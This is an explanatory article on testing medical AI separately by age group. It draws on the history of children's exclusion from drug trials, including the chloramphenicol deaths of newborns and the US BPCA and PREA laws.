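# Testing Medical AI by Age Group: What Children's Exclusion from Drug Trials Can and Cannot Teach

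## What does it mean to test medical AI by age group?

Testing medical AI by age group, or age-stratified evaluation, means measuring and reporting a system's performance separately for each age group instead of as one overall figure. For example, a hospital that buys software for finding broken bones on x-rays would see how many fractures it finds in infants, schoolchildren, teenagers and adults. The practice matters most for children, because developers build most medical AI from adults' records and hospitals use some of it on children.

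Medical AI includes several kinds of tool. Image readers look for disease on scans or outline organs, and they make up most of what regulators have seen so far. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted 952 entries on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices in November 2024, of which 723 were for radiology. Risk predictors turn a patient's measurements into a probability. One estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, and another looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in an electrocardiogram recorded while the rhythm is normal.

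Language models, which can summarize records or answer a clinician's questions, are the newest kind, and their regulation is unsettled. FDA's list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, and none of them used generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Counts of authorized devices therefore leave out language models. In August 2026 FDA asked for public comment on how it should assess devices that use generative AI. One idea in its discussion paper is a competency assessment loosely modeled on how medical schools and hospitals train and examine physicians.

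### From training data to the hospital

To train a model, developers gather records for which doctors already know the right answer, such as x-rays that radiologists have marked for fractures, and adjust the model until its outputs match those answers. A model is adult-trained if all or almost all of these records come from adults.

The next step is validation, which tests the finished model on patients whose records were not used to train it. In internal validation, these patients come from the same population as the training data, often from records that were held back, while in external validation they come from places or groups not used to build the model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports, for example, that the developers of the ovarian tumor model ADNEX used data from 5,909 patients recruited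 between 1999 and 2012. A separate study then tested the model on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumor.

Developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development, whereas FDA uses it to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, according to an account of a draft FDA guidance on AI devices by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* reports that the draft also recommends that makers test on data from sites that did not supply the training data and plan their subgroup analyses in advance. But a developer could validate a model at ten new hospitals for adults and still learn nothing about how it performs in children.

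After validation, the maker of a regulated tool seeks authorization to sell it. A hospital then buys the tool and connects it to scanners or patient records, and clinicians start to see its outputs. This last step may be the first to involve many children.

### The measures, and what an average can hide

Suppose a tool reads chest x-rays for pneumonia and gives each patient a score between 0 and 1. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the tool flags. If 100 patients have pneumonia and the tool flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the tool clears. If it clears 170 of 200 patients without pneumonia, its specificity is 85%.

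Both figures depend on the operating point, the score above which the tool reports a finding. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 might raise the number of pneumonias caught from 90 to 95 but cut the number of healthy patients cleared from 170 to 140. Choosing the operating point is a medical judgment about how to weigh missed disease against false alarms. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for ADNEX, which, according to Van Calster and colleagues, implies that surgeons would accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. They add that the weight of each error may vary with the patient's characteristics, so a threshold chosen for adults may not suit children.

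The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all operating points. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.9, the patient with pneumonia gets the higher score in nine of ten pairs. ADNEX reached 0.91 in its external validation.

Tools that outline organs or lesions need a different measure. The Dice score compares the tool's outline with an expert's on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals twice the area the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8.

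All of these are averages over whoever happens to be in the test, and an average can hide a small group almost completely. Suppose 1,000 patients have a condition, 960 of them adults and 40 of them children. The tool detects 95% of the adults, which is 912 people, and 50% of the children, which is 20. Overall sensitivity is

(912 + 20) / 1,000 = 93.2%.

A buyer who sees only the overall sensitivity has no reason to suspect that the tool misses half of the sick children. Even if it missed all 40, overall sensitivity would still be 91.2%, because children make up only 4% of the patients.

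Splitting the result by age shows the gap, but 40 children are too few to measure it precisely. With 20 of 40 detected, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in children runs from about 35% to 65%. That is enough to conclude that the tool does worse in children than in adults, but not to tell whether it finds a little over a third of the sick children or nearly two thirds. With two of four detected, the interval would run from about 15% to 85%, making the separate figure nearly useless. Age-stratified evaluation therefore requires testing enough children as well as reporting their results separately.

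The measure the developer splits by age also matters. The AUC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although following the model would then mean advising against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. Similarly, if a model ranked children correctly but gave all of them lower scores than adults, its AUC among children would be high while many sick children fell below the operating point. A useful report by age group should therefore include sensitivity and specificity at the operating point that hospitals will actually use, as well as calibration, which is how closely the model's probabilities match how often the condition occurs.

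### Who counts as a child

A single figure for children can also hide differences between age groups. Those 40 children, of whom 20 were detected, could be 20 teenagers, all detected, and 20 infants, all missed. The pediatric detection rate of 50% would then describe neither group.

Children's anatomy gives reason to expect such differences. The scoping review *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* reports that an infant's lungs look triangular, and that the diaphragm sits higher and the heart takes up proportionally more room than in an adult's chest. Software trained to outline adult lungs performs poorly on chest images from infants. In growing children the vertebrae can be slightly wedge-shaped, which is normal, but fracture detectors often flag the wedging as a fracture. Error rates can also change with age. *Lack of children in public medical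 imaging data* found that, among children under 11, adult-trained models for detecting an enlarged heart raised more false alarms the younger the child was.

FDA has age bands that a developer could use for splitting results. FDA's *Pediatric Medical Devices* lists four:

- neonates, from birth through the first 28 days
- infants, from 29 days to under 2 years
- children, from 2 to under 12 years
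- adolescents, from 12 through 21 years, up to the 22nd birthday

The bands are so wide that one includes both toddlers and 11-year-olds, and another includes both 12-year-olds and college students. Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025), in *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, object that the bands do not match established developmental milestones and that age is an imprecise proxy for physical and neurological development. They suggest that weight or developmental stage would be a better criterion for some devices. Age is practical, however, because nearly every medical record contains it.

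The upper age limit is more troublesome because the rules for devices, drugs and research set it differently. FDA's *Pediatric Information Incorporated Into Human Prescription Drug and Biological Product Labeling* (2019) generally counts patients as pediatric only until their 17th birthday. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) uses under 18 for its own count because that is the conventional clinical definition. US federal research rules use the legal age of consent to the treatments or procedures in a study, which varies by state.

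| Setting | Who is pediatric | A 17-year-old | A 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Under 22 | Pediatric | Pediatric |
| FDA, prescription drug labeling | Under 17 | Adult | Adult |
| Usual clinical definition | Under 18 | Pediatric | Adult |
| US federal research rules | Under the legal age of consent | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |

FDA conceded that including 21-year-olds was controversial and in some senses "arbitrary", as RAPS reported when the agency issued its guidance on pediatric devices. Including them also raises the number of devices that count as pediatric. FDA must report to Congress each year on high-risk devices approved for pediatric use. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 101 distinct devices in the reports for 2008 to 2017, of which 51 were not for anyone under 18 and only one was exclusively for children. An AI developer could similarly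 test a device on patients aged 18 to 21 and describe the results as pediatric while staying within FDA's definition. From here on, "child" and "pediatric" therefore mean under 18, unless a law or study sets another limit.

### Labeling and the routes to market

Labeling is the official statement of whom a drug or device is for and how to use it. Off-label use means using an authorized product for patients or purposes that its labeling does not cover. US rules require drug labeling to address pediatric use, but they have no such requirement for devices, so a maker may describe what its software does without mentioning age. Brewster and colleagues note that makers of AI devices also do not have to specify whether their testing included children. A pediatrician who reads such labeling cannot easily tell whether the authorized use covers a three-year-old, let alone whether anyone has tried the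 tool on a child that young.

How much evidence a device needs depends on its route to market. FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and its *How to Study and Market Your Device* sets out the routes that follow from them. In a 510(k), the usual route for moderate-risk devices, the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). The de novo route is for novel devices that have no predicate but whose risks ordinary regulatory controls can manage. Premarket approval, the strictest route, applies to the highest-risk devices and requires valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. For premarket approval, FDA's *Step 3* rules out using data about one device to support another.

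Almost all medical AI takes the first of these routes. In the count by Zapotoczny and colleagues, 925 of the 952 entries went through 510(k), 23 through de novo and 4 through premarket approval. The median review took 134 days for a 510(k) and 349 days for premarket approval. According to FDA, only a small percentage of 510(k)s require clinical data. So a typical AI device reaches hospitals because it resembles an earlier product, and if nobody tested that product in children, the resemblance is no evidence of how the new device performs in them.

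### The policy question

Before a medical AI system goes into use, the developer seeking authorization, the hospital installing it, or both could be required to show results by age group. The rule could require new data from children, or only a statement that none exist. For devices marketed for all ages, Zapotoczny and colleagues favor a fairly mild version, in which FDA would require or strongly encourage makers to report performance in children, or at least to justify leaving it out.

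People who debate this usually look to drug law, because medicines had a similar problem first. According to the FDA's 2019 guidance, most US drug labeling contained little or no information on use in children until the early 1990s. In response, the US Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA) rewards companies for pediatric studies, the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) requires such studies for certain drugs, and the European Union makes companies agree a paediatric investigation plan (PIP) with its regulator. Under the two US laws, labeling must describe the results of the studies whether they are positive, negative or inconclusive, which is close to what advocates of age-stratified evaluation want for software. In their study of device labeling, Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest that device makers could face requirements and incentives similar to those in the BPCA and PREA. Both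 laws are more than twenty years old, so there is a long record of how drug companies responded to them.

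## How did children come to be left out of drug trials, and what harm followed?

Unsafe vaccines killed children in the early 1900s, and unsafe medicines for infections killed more in the 1930s and 1950s. Public dismay over such deaths helped pass the US drug laws of 1902, 1938 and 1962. But none of these laws called for studies of medicines in children, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Safe and Effective Medicines for Children* (2012). Companies mostly tested drugs in adults, and doctors gave them to children anyway.

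### The disasters behind the laws of 1938 and 1962

Sulfanilamide, an early drug for streptococcal infections, was first sold as tablets and powder, but small children cannot swallow tablets. In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance before 633 shipments went out. Nobody tested it for toxicity, and no law required anyone to. *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (Institute of Medicine, 2004) reports that at least 34 children and 71 adults died of kidney failure.

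The FDA had no power to seize a medicine merely because it was deadly, so it acted on a charge of misbranding. The word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution, and Massengill's product contained no alcohol. Ballentine notes that if the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to recover it. Inspectors recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons, and those 6 caused the deaths. The next year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

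That law helped to keep thalidomide off the US market. The drug had been on sale in West Germany since 1957 and had a good reputation for treating nausea in pregnancy when a company applied to FDA in September 1960. William Silverman, a New York pediatrician who treated premature babies then, describes how loosely the company tested it in *Retrolental Fibroplasia*, on Neonatology on the Web. The company sent 2.5 million tablets to 1,267 American doctors, whom it called investigators, and told its salesmen to assure them that they need not report any results. Frances Kelsey, who handled the application at FDA, happened to read a letter in a medical journal about nerve damage in adult users and kept asking the company for more information. While she waited, doctors in Germany connected the drug with severe limb malformations in newborns. West Germany withdrew it in November 1961, and reports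 from other countries then brought the number of malformed babies into the thousands. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962, the first US law to govern how companies test a new drug's safety and efficacy.

The elixir and thalidomide disasters are evidence that drugs need testing, but not that results in adults mislead doctors about children. The elixir poisoned adults and children alike, and a few simple animal experiments would have shown the danger. Thalidomide did its worst damage to fetuses, through their mothers. The case for testing drugs by age rests much more on an antibiotic that killed newborns at doses older patients tolerated.

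### Chloramphenicol and the newborn liver

Chloramphenicol went into mass production in 1949 and worked against many kinds of bacteria. In October 1956 Hattie Alexander, an authority on infectious disease at Columbia University, told a small seminar that chloramphenicol combined with two other drugs should be tested in babies who weighed under 2,000 grams at birth. She suggested 100 mg of chloramphenicol per kilogram of body weight a day, the dose for older infants and children. Doctors in every state adopted the treatment, or variations on it, without the trial she had proposed.

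Nurses and doctors then began to see a disorder they did not recognize, now known as grey baby syndrome. Silverman writes that on the third or fourth day of life, the babies' bellies swelled, and they vomited, turned pale and breathed irregularly. Their circulation failed, their skin became grey, and within hours they died. Influenza was causing many deaths from pneumonia in the same nurseries, so no one suspected the drug at first.

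The liver attaches chloramphenicol to another molecule, glucuronic acid, and the kidneys then excrete the product. A newborn's liver does this slowly, and a premature baby's even more slowly, so each dose arrives before the body has cleared the last one and the drug builds up.

The babies collapsed after several days because the drug built up in their bodies, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an older child's body removes 90% of the drug each day, a premature baby's removes 20%, and both get the same daily dose per kilogram. The older child never has more than about 1.1 doses in its body. The baby has 1 dose on the first day, 1.8 on the second, 2.4 on the third and 3.0 on the fourth, and the amount approaches 5 if treatment continues. In real patients, the signs typically appear two to nine days after treatment starts, according to *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU*.

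*Chloramphenicol-induced gray baby syndrome* (Fang, Luo and Chen, 2026) puts the therapeutic level of chloramphenicol at 15 to 25 micrograms per milliliter of blood serum and associates the syndrome with levels above 50. An overdose stops mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, from making proteins. Cells die and release substances that disrupt the smallest blood vessels, and the heart muscle weakens. The heart then sends less blood to the liver, which clears even less of the drug, so the drug level rises further and the circulation collapses.

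Doctors in Cincinnati reported three such deaths in 1959. A controlled trial in Los Angeles that year confirmed that chloramphenicol was the cause. Babies who did not receive the drug were in the same nurseries and faced the same infections as those who did, but substantially fewer of them died. Researchers showed only afterwards that newborns metabolize the drug poorly. According to *Learning Lessons from Adverse Drug Reactions in Children*, nobody had studied how newborns metabolize any drug when doctors first gave them chloramphenicol.

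Advice published in 1960 lowered the daily dose for newborns to 25 mg per kilogram for premature babies in their first month, a quarter of what Alexander had suggested, and 50 mg for full-term babies. The dose for infants over 30 days old stayed at 100 mg. Fang and colleagues credit this advice with a large fall in poisonings, although dosing errors and accidents still cause some. Their review of 19 published cases includes three adolescents and an adult, so the drug can poison anyone who takes too much, but newborns were poisoned by smaller doses for their weight. Correcting for body weight therefore did not protect them, and a trial in ten-year-olds would not have revealed the danger, because the suggested dose was already the one for older children.

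### How the risk moved from trials to prescribing

Silverman had already seen a trial overturn a treatment he trusted. For a year and a half, his hospital had given premature babies penicillin and a sulfa drug, sulfisoxazole, to prevent infections, and nobody had noticed anything wrong. He and his colleagues then randomly assigned 193 babies to this combination or to another antibiotic, oxytetracycline. *A Difference in Mortality Rate and Incidence of Kernicterus Among Premature Infants* (1956) reported a strikingly higher death rate among the babies on the established treatment. Many of the extra deaths came from kernicterus, a form of brain damage caused by jaundice. In 1959, researchers worked out that the sulfa drug displaces the yellow pigment bilirubin from the blood protein that carries it, after which the pigment can enter the brain. Without the trial, all the babies would have received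 the harmful combination, so random assignment spared half of them.

Yet the trials drew the criticism. At least one US senator attacked the Los Angeles study for assigning babies at random, and lawyers attacked a similar trial of oxygen for premature babies. Silverman points out that the same critics did not complain about the 12 years in which doctors gave premature babies oxygen freely, without a trial, and blinded some 10,000 of them. He quotes a colleague, Smithells, who said he needed permission to give a new drug to half of his patients but not to give it to all of them.

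After 1962, a company had to prove that a drug was safe and effective for the uses on its label, and it could advertise the drug only for those uses. But doctors could prescribe an approved drug to almost anyone, so a company could test a drug in adults, label it for adults and still profit when pediatricians prescribed it. Children faced the risks of a new drug whether they took it in a trial or in ordinary practice. In a trial, researchers would at least have chosen the dose carefully, watched for harm and recorded what happened, whereas a doctor in ordinary practice might see one bad reaction and never hear about others.

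In 1968 the clinical pharmacologist Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans" in an editorial in the *Journal of Pediatrics*, and the phrase later appeared in the Senate report on the 1997 law. In 1995 the American Academy of Pediatrics explained that pediatricians often had to choose between withholding a drug that might help and prescribing it based on adult studies or anecdotes.

Many children undoubtedly did well on drugs prescribed this way, as the Institute of Medicine acknowledged in 2004, but others did not. In 1982, two decades after the thalidomide reforms, the FDA warned that 16 premature babies had died after receiving intravenous medicines that contained too much benzyl alcohol, a preservative.

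### The case for keeping children out

There are good reasons to be slow to enroll children in drug trials. A small child cannot weigh the risks and accept them for the sake of other people, as an adult volunteer can, and a parent who agrees is accepting risks that the child will bear. Researchers had also abused children's inability to refuse, and the reaction to that abuse produced much of today's regulation.

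The US government added special protections for children to its research rules in 1983, and FDA adapted them for the studies it regulates in 2001. Parents must normally give permission, and investigators generally also seek the agreement of a child who is old enough to give it. The rules then limit risk according to who stands to benefit:

- A study may carry more than minimal risk if it offers the child a prospect of direct benefit.
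- If it offers none, it must be likely to yield knowledge about the disorder or condition that the child has.
- A study that fits neither description needs a special justification, namely that it could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare.

Because of the protections for children in research, researchers can seldom give a new drug to healthy children just to see how the body handles it, a routine first step with adult volunteers. The Institute of Medicine credits these protections with curbing harmful research but adds that some have made studies in children more burdensome to run.

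Starting with adults also makes scientific sense. Investigators need some evidence of safety and efficacy in adults before they can design a good pediatric study, and children never have to take the drugs that fail in adult trials. These are strong reasons to test in adults first but much weaker reasons to test only in adults, because children will receive the drug whether or not anyone studies it in them.

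The gap in knowledge existed before the formal protections, so they cannot have created it either. By 1973, ten years before the federal rules for children, 78% of the drugs in the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, the standard US compendium of drug labeling, lacked adequate information on pediatric use. The protections may have helped to keep the gap open, but it arose because the 1962 law did not address children and because of the economics of the drug business.

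### The size of the gap

More than 80% of approved drugs had no pediatric labeling before Congress passed the first incentive in 1997, according to FDA's *Historic milestone* (2022). Earlier counts collected by the Institute of Medicine mostly agree, though the percentage depends a lot on which drugs are counted.

| Year | Drugs counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | All in the *Physicians' Desk Reference* | 78% lacked adequate pediatric labeling |
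| 1984–1989 | New drugs approved by FDA | 80% lacked pediatric labeling |
| 1991 | All in the *Physicians' Desk Reference* | 81% had a disclaimer or age restriction |
| 1991 | New drugs of potential use in children | 44% had no pediatric labeling at approval |
| 1996 | New drugs of potential use in children | 63% had no pediatric labeling at approval |

The 80% figure includes drugs that hardly any child would need, such as treatments for diseases of old age. A fairer measure counts only new drugs that children might plausibly take, and 62% of those lacked pediatric labeling across 1991 to 1997. A missing label also does not prove that evidence is missing, since government agencies and charities sometimes run good pediatric trials whose results are never added to the labeling.

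Off-label prescribing was therefore common. In 1994 US doctors wrote more than 1.6 million off-label outpatient prescriptions of nebulized albuterol, an asthma drug, for children under 12. They also wrote nearly 350,000 for the antidepressant Prozac for children under 16 and more than 200,000 for Ritalin for children under 6. Ten such drugs together accounted for over five million prescriptions. European studies from about the same time suggest that at least a third of children in hospital, and up to 90% of newborns in intensive care, received drugs off-label or without pediatric information. Later estimates of off-label use are as high as a third of outpatient prescriptions and 79% of hospitalized children.

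The last two figures are not comparable, because one counts prescriptions and the other counts patients. A child who takes ten drugs in hospital counts toward the 79% even if only one is off-label. But the pattern by setting is consistent. The sickest and youngest patients, whose bodies differ most from an adult's, are also the most likely to get drugs not labeled for them.

### Why companies did not run the trials

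Children are about a quarter of the US population, but most of them are healthy and need few medicines. Even with asthma, which people tend to think of as a childhood disease, three-quarters of Americans who have it are 18 or older. A company can therefore usually expect a better return from a trial in adults.

Pediatric trials can also cost more than their size suggests. Eligible patients are scattered, so a company needs more hospitals to recruit enough children in each age group to draw conclusions about that group. Many of the fixed costs are the same as for a large adult trial. Toddlers may need a liquid version of the drug, which the company has to develop separately. If a trial injures a child, the company may owe compensation for a lifetime of lost earnings that no one can yet estimate. Once the drug is on sale for adults, parents and doctors have less reason to enroll a child in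 a trial, especially one in which the child might get a placebo. By then the company already earns money from off-label use, so the trial may bring it few new customers.

Researchers' choice of trials still reflected these pressures long after Congress had stepped in. This shows in drug trials for nine conditions, including asthma, depression, malaria and HIV, that affect adults too but place a heavy burden on children in rich or poor countries. Children bore 59.9% of the total burden of these conditions, measured in years of healthy life lost to illness and early death. Yet of the 2,440 trials that began between 2006 and early 2011, only 292, or 12%, were pediatric, and children made up roughly 20% of the planned participants.

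Much of that contrast comes from malaria, diarrhea and chest infections in poorer countries, where drug companies expect to earn little from patients of any age. The gap was narrower for the five conditions chosen for high-income countries, where children carried 21.4% of the burden but had only 9.8% of the trials.

| Condition, high-income countries | Children's share of disease burden | Pediatric share of trials |
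|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 49.4% | 17.9% |
| Migraine | 38.8% | 9.8% |
| Schizophrenia | 30.8% | 4.6% |
| Bipolar disorder | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| Depression | 12.3% | 3.4% |

Industry was the main funder of only 36.6% of the pediatric trials, compared with 51.5% of the adult ones. Governments were the main funder of just 8.6% of the pediatric trials, so they did little to make up the difference. Half of the pediatric trials depended on nonprofit organizations, such as universities and charities, and received no industry funding.

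### Two labeling rules that changed little

Thaul's report for Congress, *FDA's Authority to Ensure That Drugs Prescribed to Children Are Safe*, describes two attempts by FDA to close the gap through labeling before Congress acted. One was a 1979 rule that created a "Pediatric use" subsection in drug labeling. To say there that a drug approved for adults also worked in children, a company needed substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. Otherwise, it had to state that safety and effectiveness in children had not been established.

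Most labels still lacked useful information. Many companies apparently thought the rule required full clinical trials in children, and did not realize that FDA could waive this. The disclaimer was also far cheaper than a trial, and it fully satisfied the rule. It was nearly useless to doctors because, as Thaul observes, it could mean that studies had found the drug ineffective in children, that they had found it unsafe, that they were inconclusive, or that nobody had done any. A rule that let AI developers meet their obligations with a statement that pediatric data were lacking would invite the same response, unless it also required them to say which of these was the case.

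With its second rule, in 1994, FDA tried to make the evidence less expensive to gather. It explained that if a drug treated the same condition in children as in adults, the adult trials could support the claim that it worked in children. Under this approach, called extrapolation, the company would have to supply, at most, pediatric data on safety and on how the body handles the drug. Only a drug with a different use in children would need full pediatric trials.

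Extrapolation removed much of the cost of pediatric studies but gave companies no new reason to pay the rest, and they could still use the disclaimer. In 1996, 63% of new drugs with a potential use in children still reached the market without pediatric labeling. That figure covers only one year's approvals, and two years is a short time to judge a rule about drug development. Congress nonetheless acted in 1997, giving companies that did the studies six more months without generic competition.

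## What did the US incentive and the US mandate achieve?

The reward that Congress created in 1997 did not require companies to do anything. Congress renewed it in 2002 through the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act (BPCA), added a mandate in 2003 through the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), and made both laws permanent in 2012. According to Thaul, FDA officials have called them the carrot and the stick. Together, the laws have added pediatric information to the labels of hundreds of drugs, though usually years after the drugs went on sale.

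### How a company earns six more months

Under BPCA, a company earns its reward in five steps:

1. The company sends FDA a proposal for studies in children.
2. If FDA decides that the results may benefit children's health, it issues a written request, which sets out the studies and a deadline.
3. The company agrees to the request or declines it.
4. The company completes the studies on time, using a form of the drug suited to each age group, such as a liquid for toddlers.
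5. FDA accepts the study reports and adds six months to the period in which it will not approve competing versions of the drug.

These conditions, listed in the U.S. Code, do not include a favorable result, so a company whose drug fails in children earns the same six months as one whose drug works. If Congress had rewarded only favorable results, companies would have had reason to avoid studying the drugs most likely to fail in children, which are the ones doctors most need to hear about.

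The second step can take months. FDA's *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, a report to Congress on the five years to June 2020, gives figures for the last three of those years. Companies sent in 170 proposals and FDA issued 48 written requests. It issued 21 of them after a single proposal, but three companies needed four or more attempts. The median time from first proposal to written request was 137 days, and the longest was 851. Some companies gave up after FDA told them their proposal was inadequate.

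FDA can ask for more under BPCA than it can require under PREA. A written request can cover a disease for which the company never planned to sell the drug, or a drug that PREA exempts.

### What the six months are worth

The extra exclusivity applies to the whole product, including its sales to adults, so the reward depends on how well the drug sells, not on how much children need it. Suppose one drug has US sales of $2 billion a year and another has $20 million. Suppose also that generic competitors would take 80% of sales as soon as they arrived, that 80% of the revenue the company keeps is profit, and that the pediatric studies cost $30 million for each drug.

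| | High-selling drug | Low-selling drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in six months | $1,000 million | $10 million |
| Sales kept from generics (80%) | $800 million | $8 million |
| Profit on those sales (80%) | $640 million | $6.4 million |
| Cost of pediatric studies | $30 million | $30 million |
| Gain or loss | $610 million gain | $23.6 million loss |

On these assumptions, a company recovers the cost of the studies only if the drug sells more than about $94 million a year. The threshold is higher if the patent has many years left, because the company pays for the studies now and collects the reward when the patent ends. With eight years to wait and a discount rate of 10%, the $640 million is worth about $300 million today, and the threshold rises to about $200 million in annual sales. A company therefore does better by running the studies late in the patent's life, which means children take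 the drug for years before it has been studied in them.

The money comes from whoever buys the drug. If generic makers charged 30% of the brand's price, patients, insurers and the government would pay $800 million for pills that would have cost $240 million as generics. That is an extra $560 million for $30 million of research. Thaul notes that when Congress renewed the laws in 2007, it weighed the cost of exclusivity, including the higher prices paid by government, against the cost of the studies. It also considered why it should pay for studies that FDA could simply require.

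Companies' decisions suggest that the reward is usually big enough for those that propose studies. In the five years to June 2020, FDA issued 96 written requests and companies accepted 92. The four that declined objected to the design of the studies, to additional studies that PREA did not require, or to the feasibility of the work, or said that too little exclusivity remained to finish in time. But this acceptance rate overstates how well the incentive works, because it leaves out companies with low-selling drugs, which have little reason to send a proposal.

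### Old drugs and public money

Once a drug has lost its patents and other protection, there is no exclusivity left to extend, so the reward is worth nothing. A generic maker that paid for a pediatric study would also benefit its competitors, who sell the same drug. Yet children take many old drugs, and newborns in intensive care take a lot of them.

BPCA therefore gave the job to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. NIH lists the off-patent drugs that most need study in children, sponsors the trials and sends the data to FDA, which has 180 days to evaluate the data and negotiate new labeling with the companies. FDA can require a company to change its labeling even if the company had no part in the trial.

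By 2019 the program had enrolled over 8,000 children in 40 trials at more than 200 sites, which had led to 11 label changes, as NIH and FDA staff reported in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Update on success of law that encourages studies of off-patent drugs* (2019). In its report to Congress, FDA counted drugs instead of label changes and found ten with changed labels. Only three of these were from the program's first 14 years. The other seven came in the next five, after NIH had set up a standing network of trial sites through Duke University in 2010.

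The program for off-patent drugs led to 11 label changes in 17 years, far fewer than the 281 products that gained pediatric information in five years under the two laws. Most of those 281 products had a company that stood to gain from pediatric studies or was legally required to do them, and the off-patent drugs had no such company. The program also has little funding. The *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2025, proposed $25 million a year for it from 2026 to 2028.

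### A rule without a statute

FDA wanted pediatric data on the drugs that companies chose not to study in children. In 1998 it issued the Pediatric Rule, which required companies to submit such data when they applied to sell new drugs. A federal court struck the rule down in October 2002 because Congress had not given FDA the power to require these studies.

A bill described that month by the U.S. Senate (2002) would have written the rule into law, but for drugs already on sale, FDA would first have had to ask the company to do the study voluntarily under BPCA. In December 2003, Congress passed PREA, which restored most of what the ruling had struck down. The law covered applications submitted since April 1999 and kept the waivers and deferrals FDA had granted under the old rule. It also extended the deadlines for deferred studies by the time between the ruling and the new law, more than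 13 months. Children waited that much longer for some results because FDA had issued the rule before it had the authority to do so.

### What PREA demands, and of which drugs

The mandate requires a company to submit data on safety, effectiveness and dosing for every relevant pediatric age group when it applies to sell a drug with a new active ingredient, or to give an existing drug a new use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. The current text, in PolicyRisk's *Research Into Pediatric Uses for Drugs and Biological Products*, also lets FDA order studies of a drug already on the market, for example when many children use it for its labeled purpose and better labeling could help them.

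PREA does not always require a full set of trials in every age group. It still allows extrapolation from adult trials, which FDA had permitted since 1994, and FDA may also extrapolate from one pediatric age group to another. Reviewers must record the scientific basis for extrapolating.

FDA must waive the studies altogether in any of three situations:

- The studies are impossible or highly impracticable, for example because there are too few patients or they live too far apart.
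- Strong evidence suggests that the drug would be ineffective or unsafe in all pediatric age groups.
- The drug offers children no meaningful benefit over existing treatments, and few children are likely to use it.

FDA can grant a partial waiver for a single age group on similar grounds, or because the company has tried and failed to make a form of the drug suitable for that group, such as a liquid for infants. If FDA grants a waiver because the drug looks unsafe or ineffective in children, the labeling must include that information.

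A deferral lets the company submit the required pediatric studies after the drug goes on sale. FDA can grant one if the drug is ready for adults before those studies are finished, or if it would be wiser to gather more safety data first. The company must supply a study plan and a timeline and report its progress every year.

PREA almost never applies to drugs for rare diseases, because it exempts uses with "orphan" status. US law offers this status, along with commercial benefits, to drugs for diseases that generally affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. Many rare diseases begin in childhood, so the exemption covers some of the drugs that children need most. In 2019, FDA told Congress that more than a third of the approved orphan uses relevant to children needed more pediatric information in their labeling.

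PREA originally did little for children with cancer either, because it covered only the disease for which the company sought approval. Children do not get the common adult lung cancers, so a lung cancer drug received a waiver even if it blocked a molecule that also drives a childhood tumor. Since August 2020, a 2017 amendment called the RACE for Children Act has required companies to study new adult cancer drugs in children if the drug's molecular target is substantially relevant to a childhood cancer, even if the drug has orphan status.

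Craven (2024), in *Study*, reports an analysis by Liu and colleagues of the 323 new drugs that FDA approved from 2015 to 2021. The orphan exemption released 124 of them (38%) from the requirement for pediatric studies, and waivers released another 70 (22%). Companies had to study the remaining 129 in children. For 32 of these, they had finished all the required studies by the time of approval. The other 97, about three in four, were approved with a total of 256 required studies unfinished.

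### What the studies put on the labels

FDA's report to Congress credits the two laws with most of the new pediatric information in the labeling of over 900 drugs. In the five years to June 2020, 281 products gained such information, a pace that would have brought the total past 1,000 about two years later. FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* counts every change separately, so a drug studied first in teenagers and later in toddlers appears twice. Some changes record a drug's approval for children, while others add a dose or advise against use.

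Several of the studies contradicted the assumption that children need only a smaller dose of the adult treatment. Thaul lists gabapentin, a seizure drug that children under five need in higher doses than adults. Doctors who reduced the adult dose for these children would have undertreated them. Buspirone treats anxiety in adults, but studies could not show that it worked in children. This does not prove that buspirone is ineffective in children, but it leaves doctors without grounds to assume that it works.

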